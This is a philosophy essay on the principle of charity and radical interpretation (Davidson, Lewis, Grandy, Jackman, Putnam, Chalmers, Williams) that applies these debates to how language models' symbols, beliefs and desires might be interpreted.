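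### What the name covers

Mara used "charity" in more than one sense. Philosophers have used the term for at least four different aims, and an interpretation can achieve one without achieving the others.

Charity can aim at agreement with the interpreter or at truth. Suppose Mara, the interpreter, wrongly believes that bats are birds, and one of Ona's sentences could mean either that they are birds or that they are not. Mara should choose the first reading if she aims for agreement and the second if she aims for truth. She can't tell the difference herself, because she thinks her own beliefs are true. Davidson wanted the interpreter to make the subject right "as far as we can tell", which in practice means right according to the interpreter's own beliefs.

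A third aim is logical coherence, which is separate from truth. A historian may believe each of the 300 claims in her book but also believe that at least one is false, because she knows that everyone makes mistakes. If exactly one claim is false, 300 of these 301 beliefs are true. But they can't all be true together, so her beliefs are inconsistent. Someone with an elaborate conspiracy theory may be consistent but wrong about nearly everything.

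The fourth aim is to interpret the subject as responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the principle of correspondence and notes that Davidson's "charity" consists of this principle and a principle of coherence. Mara relied on coherence to find "not" and "and", and on correspondence to find "wet". Correspondence applies mainly to sentences about what is in plain view. It applies less strictly to whether the moon is wet, where Ona could reasonably reach a conclusion that Mara rejects.

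Davidson sometimes described charity as maximising agreement, a description the encyclopedia calls misleading. Mara attributes to Ona the beliefs that make the most coherent story given what Mara knows about Ona's life, including some that Mara thinks are false. An atheist who maximised agreement about everything might try to interpret all churchgoers as atheists. As Jackman says, that would not be charitable if the churchgoers hold "God exists" true.

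Jackman also separates Wilson's principle from rules about rationality. If a hiker meets a bear, we might use a rule about rationality to infer that he believes he is in danger. We use Wilson's principle to help work out what his word "bear" refers to, given the sentences he holds true, not to infer his state of mind.

### Lewis's version

*Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker's *Lewis on intentionality*. Mara had only what she could observe, but Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. We do not know his beliefs or desires, or what his words mean. Our physical knowledge of Karl is like our knowledge of a trained neural network whose every weight and activation we can read.

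Lewis asked how these facts determine three others: Karl's attitudes as we would express them in our language, the meanings of his sentences, and his attitudes as he would express them in his own language. He proposed six constraints on the answer. Suppose Karl speaks German and is standing at a bus stop.

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what we would in his place. If he has seen the bus come round the corner, he believes that it is coming.
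- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up, he has beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up.
- **Truthfulness.** His sentences have meanings that fit his beliefs, on the assumption that he generally tries to speak the truth. If he says "Der Bus kommt" when he believes that the bus is coming, that is some evidence of what the sentence means.
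- **Generativity.** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** What he believes, expressed in his own language, normally shows in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle.** His attitudes come out the same in either language. If "Der Bus kommt" means that the bus is coming, and Karl believes that it is coming, then he believes what "Der Bus kommt" says.

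Rationalization alone would be too easy to satisfy. Whatever Karl does, we could say he wanted to do exactly that. We could also say he raised his arm because he wanted lightning to strike him and believed that raised arms attract it. Charity rules this out, because hardly anyone with Karl's history would have those attitudes at a bus stop.

Lewis preferred to apply the constraints in order. He would use charity and rationalization to get from the physical facts to Karl's attitudes, then truthfulness and generativity to get from those attitudes to the meanings of Karl's sentences. The triangle principle would then give Karl's attitudes as expressed in his own language.

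Davidson would have objected to the first step. He doubted that we can attribute precise beliefs to anyone whose speech we have not yet interpreted. If a dog chases a cat and barks up at a tree, we may say that it thinks the cat is up there, but we can't tell whether it thinks of the cat as an enemy or as the thing it chased yesterday. Lewis has more evidence than a dog's owner, because the physical facts about Karl include everything he is disposed to say. But these dispositions help to identify his beliefs only if we can interpret the sentences, so it is doubtful that we could determine his attitudes in full detail before interpreting his language.

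Jackman also objects that Lewis asks only that Karl more or less satisfy the constraints. Jackman doesn't see how a rule that holds only more or less could determine what a word refers to. But Lewis thought of these principles as parts of a common-sense theory that implicitly defines "belief", "desire" and "meaning", and his method of defining terms already allowed for an imperfect fit, so the right interpretation could be the one that fits the theory best. Jackman's more serious objection is that Lewis gives little argument for including charity in the theory at all.

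In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically. His original question would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being, but Karl belongs to a kind, and facts about its other members may bear on what is going on in him.

### Humanity in place of charity

Suppose a guest arrives at a party, sees a man with a martini glass, and says, "The man drinking the martini is a philosopher." The glass contains water, and the man is a dentist. Another man, who is a philosopher, is drinking a martini in the garden, where the guest can't see him. If we aim only to make the guest right, we should say that he believes something true about the man in the garden. But the guest has never seen or heard of that man, so it would be a mystery how he came to have such a belief.

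In *Reference, meaning, and belief*, Grandy (1973) proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity, under which we should attribute to people the attitudes we would have in their circumstances, including the mistakes. We too would have taken the water for a martini, so we should say the guest has a false belief about the man in front of him. The principle also gives the right answer about Ona. If we had grown up without any science and found the grass soaked after clear nights, we might also have thought the moon was wet.

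Lewis's charity is already close to this, since it is based on what we would believe in Karl's place. So is Davidson's principle of correspondence. Humanity is therefore a rival mainly to the simpler rule of making people right as often as possible. Jackman denies that the party is a counterexample even to Wilson's principle, which concerns what the guest's words refer to in his language. The principle only has to get right that "man" applies to men and "martini" to a drink, and it can leave open whom the guest had in mind. This reply seems correct, but if charity doesn't determine whom the guest was thinking about, we need a further principle for that, and humanity is the obvious candidate.

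The principle of humanity has its own difficulty, because an interpreter who asks what she would believe in someone else's place has to decide which of her own characteristics to keep. If a sighted interpreter imagines only standing where a blind man stands, she will attribute to him beliefs about colours he can't see. She has to imagine being blind too, but if a subject's senses and way of reasoning were very different from hers, her own judgment might be little help.

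### Whether interpreters have a choice

Davidson came to think "charity" was a misleading name, because it suggests kindness. "Charity is forced on us", he wrote, because we can't understand others unless we count them right about most things.

Davidson argued that a belief's place among other beliefs determines what it is about. If a man said enough things like "I open my hamburger when it rains", we would conclude that he meant something else by "hamburger". Davidson inferred that anyone who has a false belief about something must also have many true ones about it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he held on the same grounds that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's beliefs were radically different from ours.

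Bennett suspects that this argument assumes we can think about a thing only by means of a description that fits it. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano was false, yet he could still think about Peano. The hamburger example supports a weaker conclusion, that too much error makes it unclear what somebody is talking about when nothing else connects him with it. Bennett asks what is unintelligible about a creature with such unlucky senses and so weak an intellect that most of its beliefs about simple matters are false. He finds Davidson's claim that we must find a great deal of reason in other people more plausible than his further claim that we must find a great deal of truth in them.

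Davidson also had to show that beliefs are mostly true, not just that interpreters must agree with them, because two people who were both wrong about everything could agree completely. He therefore imagined an interpreter who knows everything. To interpret us, she must find that we mostly agree with her, and since she is always right, we must be mostly right too. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the premise that nobody can interpret people without sharing most of their beliefs. Bennett objects that it seems quite possible for such an interpreter to understand people who were mostly wrong, and if so, the premise is false.

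For interpretation, Davidson needs much less. Bennett thinks it is enough if an interpreter who knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, can reach well-founded conclusions about which of them are true. Assuming that the speaker makes no mistakes is just the simplest way to begin. Mara did this with "bru", and she was free to drop the assumption when she came to the case of the moon.

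### Scepticism and the order of interpretation

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) rejects Davidson's claim that interpretation must be charitable. Philosophers have long worried that our beliefs about the external world, or about other people's minds, might be largely false. This worry could not arise if having beliefs required them to be mostly true, and McGinn thinks it absurd that a fact about interpretation could dispose of it so easily.

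Davidson held that massive error is unintelligible, so he accepted the consequence that McGinn finds absurd, and pointing to it alone doesn't settle the dispute. But the sceptic's worry seems to make sense, and Davidson's arguments are not strong enough to show that it doesn't, which gives McGinn an advantage.

One can keep Wilson's principle without accepting Davidson's conclusion. Jackman distinguishes interpretations that make the *most* beliefs true from interpretations that make beliefs *mostly* true. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs that he would express with the name "Aristotle". Seven are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else. If the beliefs have equal weight, the name refers to the first man under Wilson's principle, although eight of the fifteen beliefs are false of him. The principle selects the best available interpretation but doesn't require that interpretation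 to make most beliefs true. McGinn's objection therefore works against Davidson's claim that most beliefs must be true but not against Wilson's principle.

McGinn prefers a method in which the interpreter first works out how things look to the subject, and only then what he believes and means. If a traveller in the desert sees a mirage, the interpreter attributes to him the experience of seeing water, and from that the false belief that there is water ahead. She doesn't have to suppose that his beliefs are mostly true, but she presumably has to suppose that his eyes work much like hers, or she couldn't tell how the desert looks to him. That assumption is close to correspondence, although it concerns his experiences rather than his beliefs.

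### People who reason badly

If charity requires us to interpret people as logical, some experiments on human reasoning seem to refute it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly objected that we have no trouble attributing false and even inconsistent beliefs to people. Sometimes the inconsistency seems quite reasonable, as when a historian believes each claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Christopher Cherniak added that no human brain can check all its beliefs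 for consistency.

Some philosophers responded by weakening the principle. They require only minimal rationality, treat charity as a rule of thumb that may be wrong, or replace it with the principle of humanity. Davidson would respond that we can identify a mistake only against a background of things that people get right. The experiment shows that people made an error about probability only if they understood "bank teller", "feminist" and "and" in the usual way, which the experimenters assumed. This is a good answer to the claim that the evidence refutes charity altogether. Charity also gives experimenters a reason to check how people understood the options. Some people may have taken "a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, in which case their answer was no mistake. An experimenter can test this by changing the first option to "a bank teller, whether or not she is active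 in the feminist movement".

Jackman thinks that Wilson's principle needs no weakening, because Goldman's objection concerns which sentences people hold true, and Wilson's principle takes those sentences as given, however badly people have reasoned their way to them. If someone holds two contradictory sentences true, no interpretation can make both true, and under Wilson's principle we should choose one that makes the more entrenched sentence true. So studies of bad reasoning count against Davidson's principle of coherence if it requires people to be very logical, but not against Wilson's principle.

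### Rain from air conditioners

Even if charity doesn't misdescribe how people reason, it may still give their words the wrong reference. Jackman discusses a man who walks down the street, feels water dripping from the air conditioners above, and says, "It's raining." Under charity, it seems that "rain" should cover this water, since that would make his statement true, but it would also make false his belief that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. He is much less willing to give up that belief than his casual remark, which he would take back if he looked up.

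Names are a harder test for Wilson's principle of charity, because it resembles the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the beliefs we associate with it. Luke's belief about Peano fits Gödel, so the principle seems to imply, wrongly, that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Gödel.

Jackman replies that many of a speaker's most important commitments are ones he never states. Luke takes it for granted that he learned the name from people who were using it for somebody, and that he uses it for the same person. If a logician told him who proved the theorem, he would say that he had been wrong about Peano, not that he had been talking about Gödel all along. His commitment to using the name as others do is therefore more entrenched than his belief about the theorem. Once we take account of this, the principle of charity leads to the right interpretation, on which Luke is referring to Peano.

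We can test whether Luke has this unstated commitment by correcting him and seeing what he says. This helps answer the worry that a defender of the principle could invent such a commitment for every case that seems to count against it. Jackman also accepts that if speakers showed no sign of the commitment, we would have no reason to say that their names refer to whoever is at the other end of the chain.

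The same idea supplies the argument for charity that Jackman finds missing in Wilson and Lewis. When we discover that two of our commitments conflict, we keep the one we are more attached to and conclude that we were wrong about the other. We can't help interpreting ourselves charitably in this sense. Understanding another person means seeing the world from her point of view, so Jackman argues that we should interpret her as she would interpret herself if she knew what we know. This does not mean attributing our knowledge to her. If she points at a salamander and says "That's a lizard", we should say that she believes, falsely, that it is a lizard, even though she would change her mind if we corrected her. What she would say after the correction only helps to show what she meant by "lizard".

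For Jackman, charity is part of what determines the meanings of a speaker's words, as well as a way to find them out. It can determine them only to the extent that the speaker has a settled way of resolving conflicts among her commitments. She might instead give up one belief to keep a second, the second to keep a third, and the third to keep the first. Jackman accepts that in such a case there may be no definite fact about how much weight each belief has, and so none about exactly what her words mean.

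## What functional roles leave undetermined and what charity adds

Functional roles do not seem to be enough to determine meaning, which leaves something for Jackman's principle of charity to add. If a word's role includes every inference that a speaker makes with it, hardly any two speakers mean the same thing by any word. And even when we know a system's roles completely, they may fit more than one assignment of contents.

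### If every inference counts

Some defenders of the theory accept holism, the view that every inference involving an expression contributes to its meaning. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes the meaning of an expression to be its role in the complete system of expressions. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, uses the example of rattling snakes to illustrate a difficulty with holism. Suppose Omar infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and Ruth doesn't. If this inference is part of what the words mean, then Omar and Ruth mean different things by "snake". So when Omar says that rattling snakes are dangerous and Ruth says that they aren't, she isn't denying what he said. They can't agree about snakes either, because they are sure to differ in some other belief about them. And Omar can't change his mind, because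 the sentence he later rejects won't mean what it meant when he accepted it.

The same problem would arise throughout a language model's training. Each training step adjusts the weights, and so changes at least a few of the inferences the model is disposed to make. If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, the model's word "dog" gets a new meaning at each step. A developer who trained the model to stop writing that dogs can't swim would have replaced its belief with one about something slightly different, rather than corrected a false belief about dogs.

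Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, think a determined holist could put up with all this. They offer another argument, which they consider more damaging because it concerns how language works. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. This explains how people can understand sentences they have never heard, and why any language that can say that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John. Fodor and Lepore argue:

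1. Meanings are compositional.
2. Inferential roles are not.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

They support the second premise with the phrase "brown cow". We can infer "animal" from it because we can from "cow", and "not green" because we can from "brown". But a farmer who thinks that brown cows are dangerous also infers "dangerous" because of that belief, and this inference does not seem to come from either word.

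Treating roles as probabilities doesn't obviously help, because the probability that a cow is dangerous and the probability that a brown thing is dangerous don't determine the probability that a brown cow is. Suppose the farmer believes that his district has 1,000 cows and 5,000 brown things, that ten of the cows are brown, and that nine of those ten are the only dangerous things there. He then gives a cow a 0.9 percent probability of being dangerous, a brown thing 0.18 percent, and a brown cow 90 percent. His neighbour agrees about the numbers of cows and brown things, but thinks the only dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown bears. She gives cows and brown things the same probabilities as he does, but gives brown cows a probability of zero.

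The obvious repair is to count only analytic inferences, which are valid because of the meanings of the words, and so exclude the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous". But explaining meaning by analytic inferences is circular if we then explain those inferences by meaning. Quine had also persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between analytic inferences and the rest. Fodor and Lepore conclude that we can't accept together that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that Quine was right. They grant that compositionality makes some inferences analytic, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown". But functional role semantics also needs inferences like the one from "cow" to "animal", which compositionality doesn't make analytic.

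Block replied that we can put the inference from "cow" to "dangerous if brown" into the role of "cow". The role of "brown cow" then does follow from the roles of its parts. In the example, the role of "this cow is dangerous" includes how probable the sentence is given that the cow is brown, which is 90 percent for the farmer and zero for his neighbour. So their roles for "cow" were different from the start. This answers the argument about brown cows, but only by making the role of "cow" enormous, so the original worry about holism becomes more pressing. If the role of "cow" already contains the role of every sentence with "cow" in it, it no longer explains how anyone works out the meaning of a new sentence from a few familiar words. Block accepted that a separate psychological theory would have to explain that.

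### Fewer inferences, or similar ones

In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) holds that only some inferences matter to a word's meaning, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one to "untidy". Roughly, the inferences that matter are a priori, which a thinker can justify without evidence from experience. Chalmers thinks that Quine's arguments against such distinctions fail. But whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on the contents of the thoughts involved, so he looks for psychological signs that can be described without referring to content. The thinker might find the inference primitively compelling, in Peacocke's sense, or might never be willing to give it up, or the inference might have a distinctive feel. Chalmers admits that none of these signs is perfect, and he thinks the most serious objection to his view is the difficulty of picking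 out the right inferences without circularity.

An engineer could test a language model for the second sign by giving it text that contradicts its inferences and seeing which ones it still makes. However, the model might still infer that a bachelor is untidy simply because its training text repeated that claim so often.

Another answer to holism is that speakers need only similar roles, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore object that nobody has "the slightest idea of how to do it", and that the arguments against sameness of meaning work equally well against similarity. This seems too pessimistic about structure, since we can sometimes compare two networks of relations as wholes, as researchers do when they align the word vectors of two languages. Speakers can also disagree without sharing the same role. Chalmers thinks people often use a name with somewhat different contents, and can still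 communicate if the contents are not too different and the name refers to the same thing. Omar and Ruth disagree about the same animals if both their words refer to snakes. Likewise, a training step can correct what a model believes about dogs if "dog" refers to dogs before and after.

So holism is much less of a problem if something keeps reference constant while roles change. The overall pattern of roles may not be enough to do this, because it could match the world in more than one way.

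### Two symbols that can change places

Suppose an engineer finds two symbols, M and N, in a program with these four rules:

- From "x is M", infer "x is an animal".
- From "x is N", infer "x is an animal".
- From "x is M", infer "x is not N".
- From "x is N", infer "x is not M".

All four rules are correct whether M means cat and N means dog or the reverse. Swapping the two letters throughout gives the same four rules in a different order, so the program's inferences give no reason to prefer either interpretation.

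More rules of the same sort don't determine which symbol means "cat" and which means "dog". Block noticed that the standard truths about cats have exact counterparts for dogs, since cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies. If the engineer finds that m's grow into M's and n's grow into N's, she can swap m and n along with M and N. A rule that takes the program from "x is N" to "x barks" would break the symmetry only if she already knew that the symbol she reads as "barks" didn't mean "meows".

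Now suppose she connects a camera, and the program accepts "x is M" whenever a cat is in front of it but never when a dog is. The symbols no longer have mirror-image roles. On a long-armed theory, the role of M now includes cats, which is a good reason to say M means cat. The input also helps us interpret symbols not directly connected to the camera. If m's grow into M's, then m means kitten. If the only question was which of M and N meant cat and which meant dog, then N must mean dog.

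But the rules require only that N's are animals and not cats, so N could mean horse. The engineer would need another input, or many more inferences, to rule that out. The camera input also doesn't determine whether M covers a toy cat that looks just like a real one. An input attached to one symbol also constrains the meanings of others, but only as much as the inferences linking them allow.

The solution creates a problem for anyone who wants only analytic inferences to count. Block points out that if the look of a dog is part of the role of "dog", it is hard to justify excluding the inference from "dog" to "barks" on the ground that it isn't analytic.

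### Putnam's permutation argument

Few real networks are as symmetrical as this one, but Putnam's 1981 argument doesn't need symmetry, because he rearranges the things the symbols refer to and leaves the symbols where they are.

Start with an ordinary interpretation of a language. Let f be a permutation of all the objects there are, which means that f sends each object to an object, never sends two to the same one, and leaves none out. We can use f to build a second interpretation:

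- If a name refers to the object d on the first interpretation, it refers to f(d) on the second.
- A predicate applies to f(d) on the second interpretation if and only if it applies to d on the first. Words for relations, such as "on", work in the same way.

Every sentence then has the same truth value on both interpretations. If a refers to d on the first interpretation, "a is F" is true on the second if and only if F applies to f(d) on the second. By the second rule, that holds if and only if F applies to d on the first. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because their parts do. Sentences with "everything" keep theirs because f leaves no object out.

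For example, in a world that contains only a cat called Tib, a dog called Rex and a cup, f could send the cat to the dog, the dog to the cup, and the cup to the cat. On the second interpretation, "Tib" then refers to the dog, and "is asleep" applies to the dog if and only if the cat is asleep. So "Tib is asleep" is true in exactly the same situations as before, although "Tib" now refers to the wrong animal.

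Since truth values stay the same in every situation, any inference that preserved truth still does. The argument therefore applies to any theory that uses only truth-preserving inference to fix reference. It also applies to charity, because a speaker makes exactly as many true statements on one interpretation as on the other. We could use Wilson's rule to choose between Julius Caesar and Prasutagus because we already knew what "Gaul" and "conquered" meant. If we apply the rule to a whole language at once, we cannot use the number of true sentences to decide which interpretation is right, even if we give the sentences different weights.

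### Charity as a rule for assigning contents

A theory that explains contents by roles needs a rule for deriving contents from roles, and charity can supply the rule that roles alone don't provide. On the standard proposal, as Chalmers describes it, a concept has whatever content makes the inferences that involve it, or a special group of them, as truth-preserving or as rational as possible. This is already a principle of charity about inferences, and the engineer used it when she concluded that ★ meant "and".

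Under a fuller version of the principle of charity, an interpreter would choose the assignment that makes the system's inferences reasonable and its beliefs fit its evidence. Charity then favours reading M as cat, because the program with the camera would believe that there is a cat in front of it when the camera shows one, whereas if M meant dog, the program would mistake every cat it sees for a dog, even though the image is clear and its other inferences are in order. On this account, functional roles supply the facts about the system, and charity is the rule that matches those facts with contents.

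In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers notes that the two approaches can be close. Interpretationists typically look for the contents that make a whole subject most rational, while inferentialists typically look for the contents that make certain key inferences valid. Chalmers prefers validity, partly because rationality is a normative notion that would itself need explaining.

This rule still does not exclude Putnam's permutations. When the camera shows Tib asleep, the program's belief fits its evidence equally well on both interpretations, because they make the whole sentence true in the same situations. Davidson accepted this indeterminacy of reference and thought it harmless, since the interpreter still knows when each sentence is true. But if he is right, there is no definite fact about what "hamburger" refers to, whether a model or a cook uses the word. Anyone who thinks the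 cook knows what it refers to needs a further constraint.

### Natural properties

Lewis proposed such a constraint in the 1980s. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really resemble each other. Being a cat is a fairly natural property, but being a thing that f maps a sleeper to is not, because a dog may have that property today and a cup tomorrow. Lewis held that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation assigns the more natural properties.

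Putnam had already objected that any further condition on reference is just more theory. If we add the sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" to what we believe, we can reinterpret that sentence along with the rest. Lewis answered that his condition requires our words to refer to natural properties, whether or not we ever say so, and does not require any such sentence to come out true. This answer seems right, and a causal theorist can say the same about the camera. Cats themselves have to cause the program to accept M, not whatever "cats" might refer to after a permutation.

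Lewis's constraint looks less arbitrary if charity itself supports it. Suppose the program has recorded a hundred M's that purred and expects the next one to purr. This inference is reasonable if M means cat, but very odd if M means "cat until Friday, and toaster from then on". An interpreter who wants the program's generalisations to be reasonable therefore has a reason to choose the more natural property, and the same reason to prefer plus to quus. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, explains the preference for natural properties in this way, arguing that we can predict it from facts about human psychology and rationality.

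Naturalness doesn't settle every choice between readings. Being a dog is as natural as being a cat, so without the camera, interpreters couldn't have used naturalness to choose between the two readings of M. And many words, such as "stamp" and "hamburger", don't refer to natural kinds. The preference for natural readings must therefore be a matter of degree, and interpreters must weigh it against how well each reading fits what the system does.

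### Starting from perception

Williams combines an account of perception and the control of movement with charity about everything else. He begins with a thermostat containing a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. The strip's function is to bend in a certain way at a certain temperature so that the thermostat can keep the room's temperature steady, and this function is why the bend represents that temperature. Williams thinks human perceptual states get their content in roughly the same way, and he gives a parallel account of the states that control movement.

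Williams doesn't extend this account to beliefs and desires. Suppose Sally believes, on good evidence, that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and it then falls down. Her belief was false, but nothing in her malfunctioned. Harry may want world peace and never bring it about, simply because he lacks the influence. Williams uses a version of radical interpretation for these states, which lie between perception and action. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational, given what her perceptions and intentions already represent.

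Even with perception fixed, some permutations remain possible. Perception and action concern only a limited region around a person, so an interpreter could keep the contents about things inside this bubble and rearrange those about things outside it. Williams calls this the Bubble Puzzle. He responds that rationality, in his sense, takes more than coherence. A rational person also learns from experience in the right way and responds to good reasons, and the rearranged contents would make her unreasonable in those respects.

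Chalmers thinks Williams can already explain how someone thinks about distances greater than she can see. If her perception represents one object as a metre from another, her thoughts can inherit the concept of a metre, and she can then think about something 200 metres away even if she can see only 100 metres. Chalmers also doubts that morality or good learning from experience helps to determine content. We can easily imagine someone who is entirely amoral, and with a little more effort someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. It is much harder to imagine someone who accepts "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "it rained" but regularly refuses to conclude that the grass is wet. This contrast is a good reason to give simple logic more weight than morality. It is a less convincing reason to discount learning from experience, because if someone has no expectation that cats will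 go on behaving like cats, it is unclear why M should mean cat after Friday.

In Chalmers's theory, a small group of basic concepts gets its content without inference, and other concepts get theirs from their inferential relations to that group. His candidates for the basic group include concepts of colour, space, time and number. For other concepts, he builds on a suggestion by Rudolf Carnap. To find out what someone means by "horse", we can describe or show her many cases and ask which are horses. Her dispositions to judge the cases determine what the word applies to. In his work on interpreting AI, Chalmers describes the same combination in terms of information and use. Information, or what causes a state, seems the better guide to content in perception, while use, or what the state leads to, seems better for abstract concepts such as democracy.

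Both theories give charity a starting point, but they also reveal a difficulty for a model trained only on text, whose inputs are tokens. If the model's first layer of content concerns only words, everything those words are about lies outside its bubble. Chalmers's solution would require the model's inferences to extend from words to things, as the perceiver's inferences extend from one metre to 200.

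### Planners and rewards

Desires raise the same problem in a form we can state mathematically. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer people's desires from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is exactly that behaviour.

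Suppose a diner can choose a hamburger or a salad, and always chooses the hamburger. At least four pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for hamburger | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher reward | 0.8 | 0.3 | Hamburger |
| Choose the lower reward | −0.8 | −0.3 | Hamburger |
| Choose the hamburger regardless | 0 | 0 | Hamburger |
| Choose the hamburger regardless | −1 | 1 | Hamburger |

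In the first row the diner likes hamburgers more and acts sensibly. The second row reverses both the rewards and the planner, so the diner likes salad more but reliably picks what he likes less. The last row illustrates the general result that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour given that reward function, since a planner may ignore the rewards altogether.

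The differences matter to anyone who wants to help the diner. If the first row is right and a robot waiter acts on the second, it brings him the salad, which is worth 0.3 to him instead of 0.8. Watching him for longer would not help the robot work out which row is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first row gives a program for the second, and the same change turns the second back into the first. So the two pairs are almost equally simple in any reasonable programming language.

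A preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. In one of the simplest pairs, the diner wants nothing and just behaves as he does, and in another he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at each moment. A realistic pair has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair that includes such details would be more complex than the simplest ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

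They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that she can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's charity principle is one such assumption, and it was needed to rule out the Karl who raised his arm hoping lightning would strike him.

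A functionalist might object that the second row doesn't describe a possible diner. Chalmers mentions the principle that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. On this principle, a state that always steers the diner away from salad is not a desire for salad. This is plausible, but it still assumes rationality, now as part of the definition of desire. Applied strictly, the principle also implies that a man who keeps losing at chess wants to lose, so the interpreter still has to decide how much irrationality to allow.

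Looking inside the system would help, but the observer in this argument can't do that. An engineer could rule out the last two rows, because a network that compares two numbers before it chooses is different from one that outputs "hamburger" regardless. But the first two rows might describe the same mechanism. If she finds a component that stores 8 for the hamburger and 3 for the salad, and another that selects the larger number, she still can't tell from these components whether a larger number stands for something better or something worse.

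### Concepts the interpreter lacks

An interpreter who uses charity has to judge what is reasonable, and she will use her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence that these standards vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An account of someone's desires and biases therefore partly reflects the culture and history of whoever produced it.

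The problem is worse if the subject isn't human. Williams says his theory gives familiar results for people because our theories of rationality were designed for people. To apply his theory to an alien mind, we would need an account of alien rationality, or an account of rationality that presupposes nothing about the thinker, and he says we have neither. Chalmers allows that an AI system might have attitudes to propositions that no sentence of our language expresses, so we would need new notation to write them down.

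The Othello network is a mild example. Researchers could read its board more easily once they looked for the mover's and the opponent's discs instead of black and white ones, but those are human concepts too. Suppose a model has a symbol that is active for most burned food, some kinds of rust and a few positions in chess, and predicts text well by treating them all alike. An interpreter could read the symbol as "burned" and count the rust and the chess as mistakes. Or she could say that the symbol has a content she has no word for, and that the model has made no mistakes. The wish to make the model right favours the second reading, while the preference for natural properties seems to favour the first. Lewis thought that naturalness is objective, but the interpreter has only her own sense of which things resemble each other.

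Charity doesn't limit the interpreter to concepts she already has. A student can acquire the concept of force without a definition, and a historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as the old chemists did. The interpreter can similarly check what the model infers from the symbol. If it draws the same conclusions about rust as about food left on the heat too long, the better reading is that the symbol means "burned" and the model makes some mistakes. If it draws different conclusions about rust and they keep turning out true, she has evidence of a concept she doesn't share. But she can recognise this only if she understands enough of those conclusions to check them.

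## Whether being interpretable is enough for having beliefs and meanings

When an interpreter works out that a model's symbol means "burned", she seems to discover something that was already true. Interpretationists, also called interpretivists, can accept this, because they hold that to have beliefs and meanings is to be correctly interpretable as having them, whether or not anyone does the interpreting. On this view, a hermit whom no one has met believes that his roof leaks, because anyone who saw him put a bucket under the drip would be right to say so.

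In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report two distinctions that the philosopher William Child drew within interpretationism. The first is between interpretationists who say that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it and those who say only that the two always go together. The second is between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Dennett, Davidson and Lewis disagree mainly about which conditions to add.

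### Three versions

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes Dennett's account of the intentional stance, his method for predicting behaviour. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, if a customer with an empty glass sees the waiter come out of the kitchen, we predict that she will try to catch his eye. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

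Whether the method predicts well depends on how it compares with other methods. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives three standards for the comparison: the predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we can only tell when it wants this by seeing whether it falls, so the desire doesn't help us predict anything. A woman's desire for coffee lets us predict that she will buy a cup this morning, won't want a fifth, and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculations.

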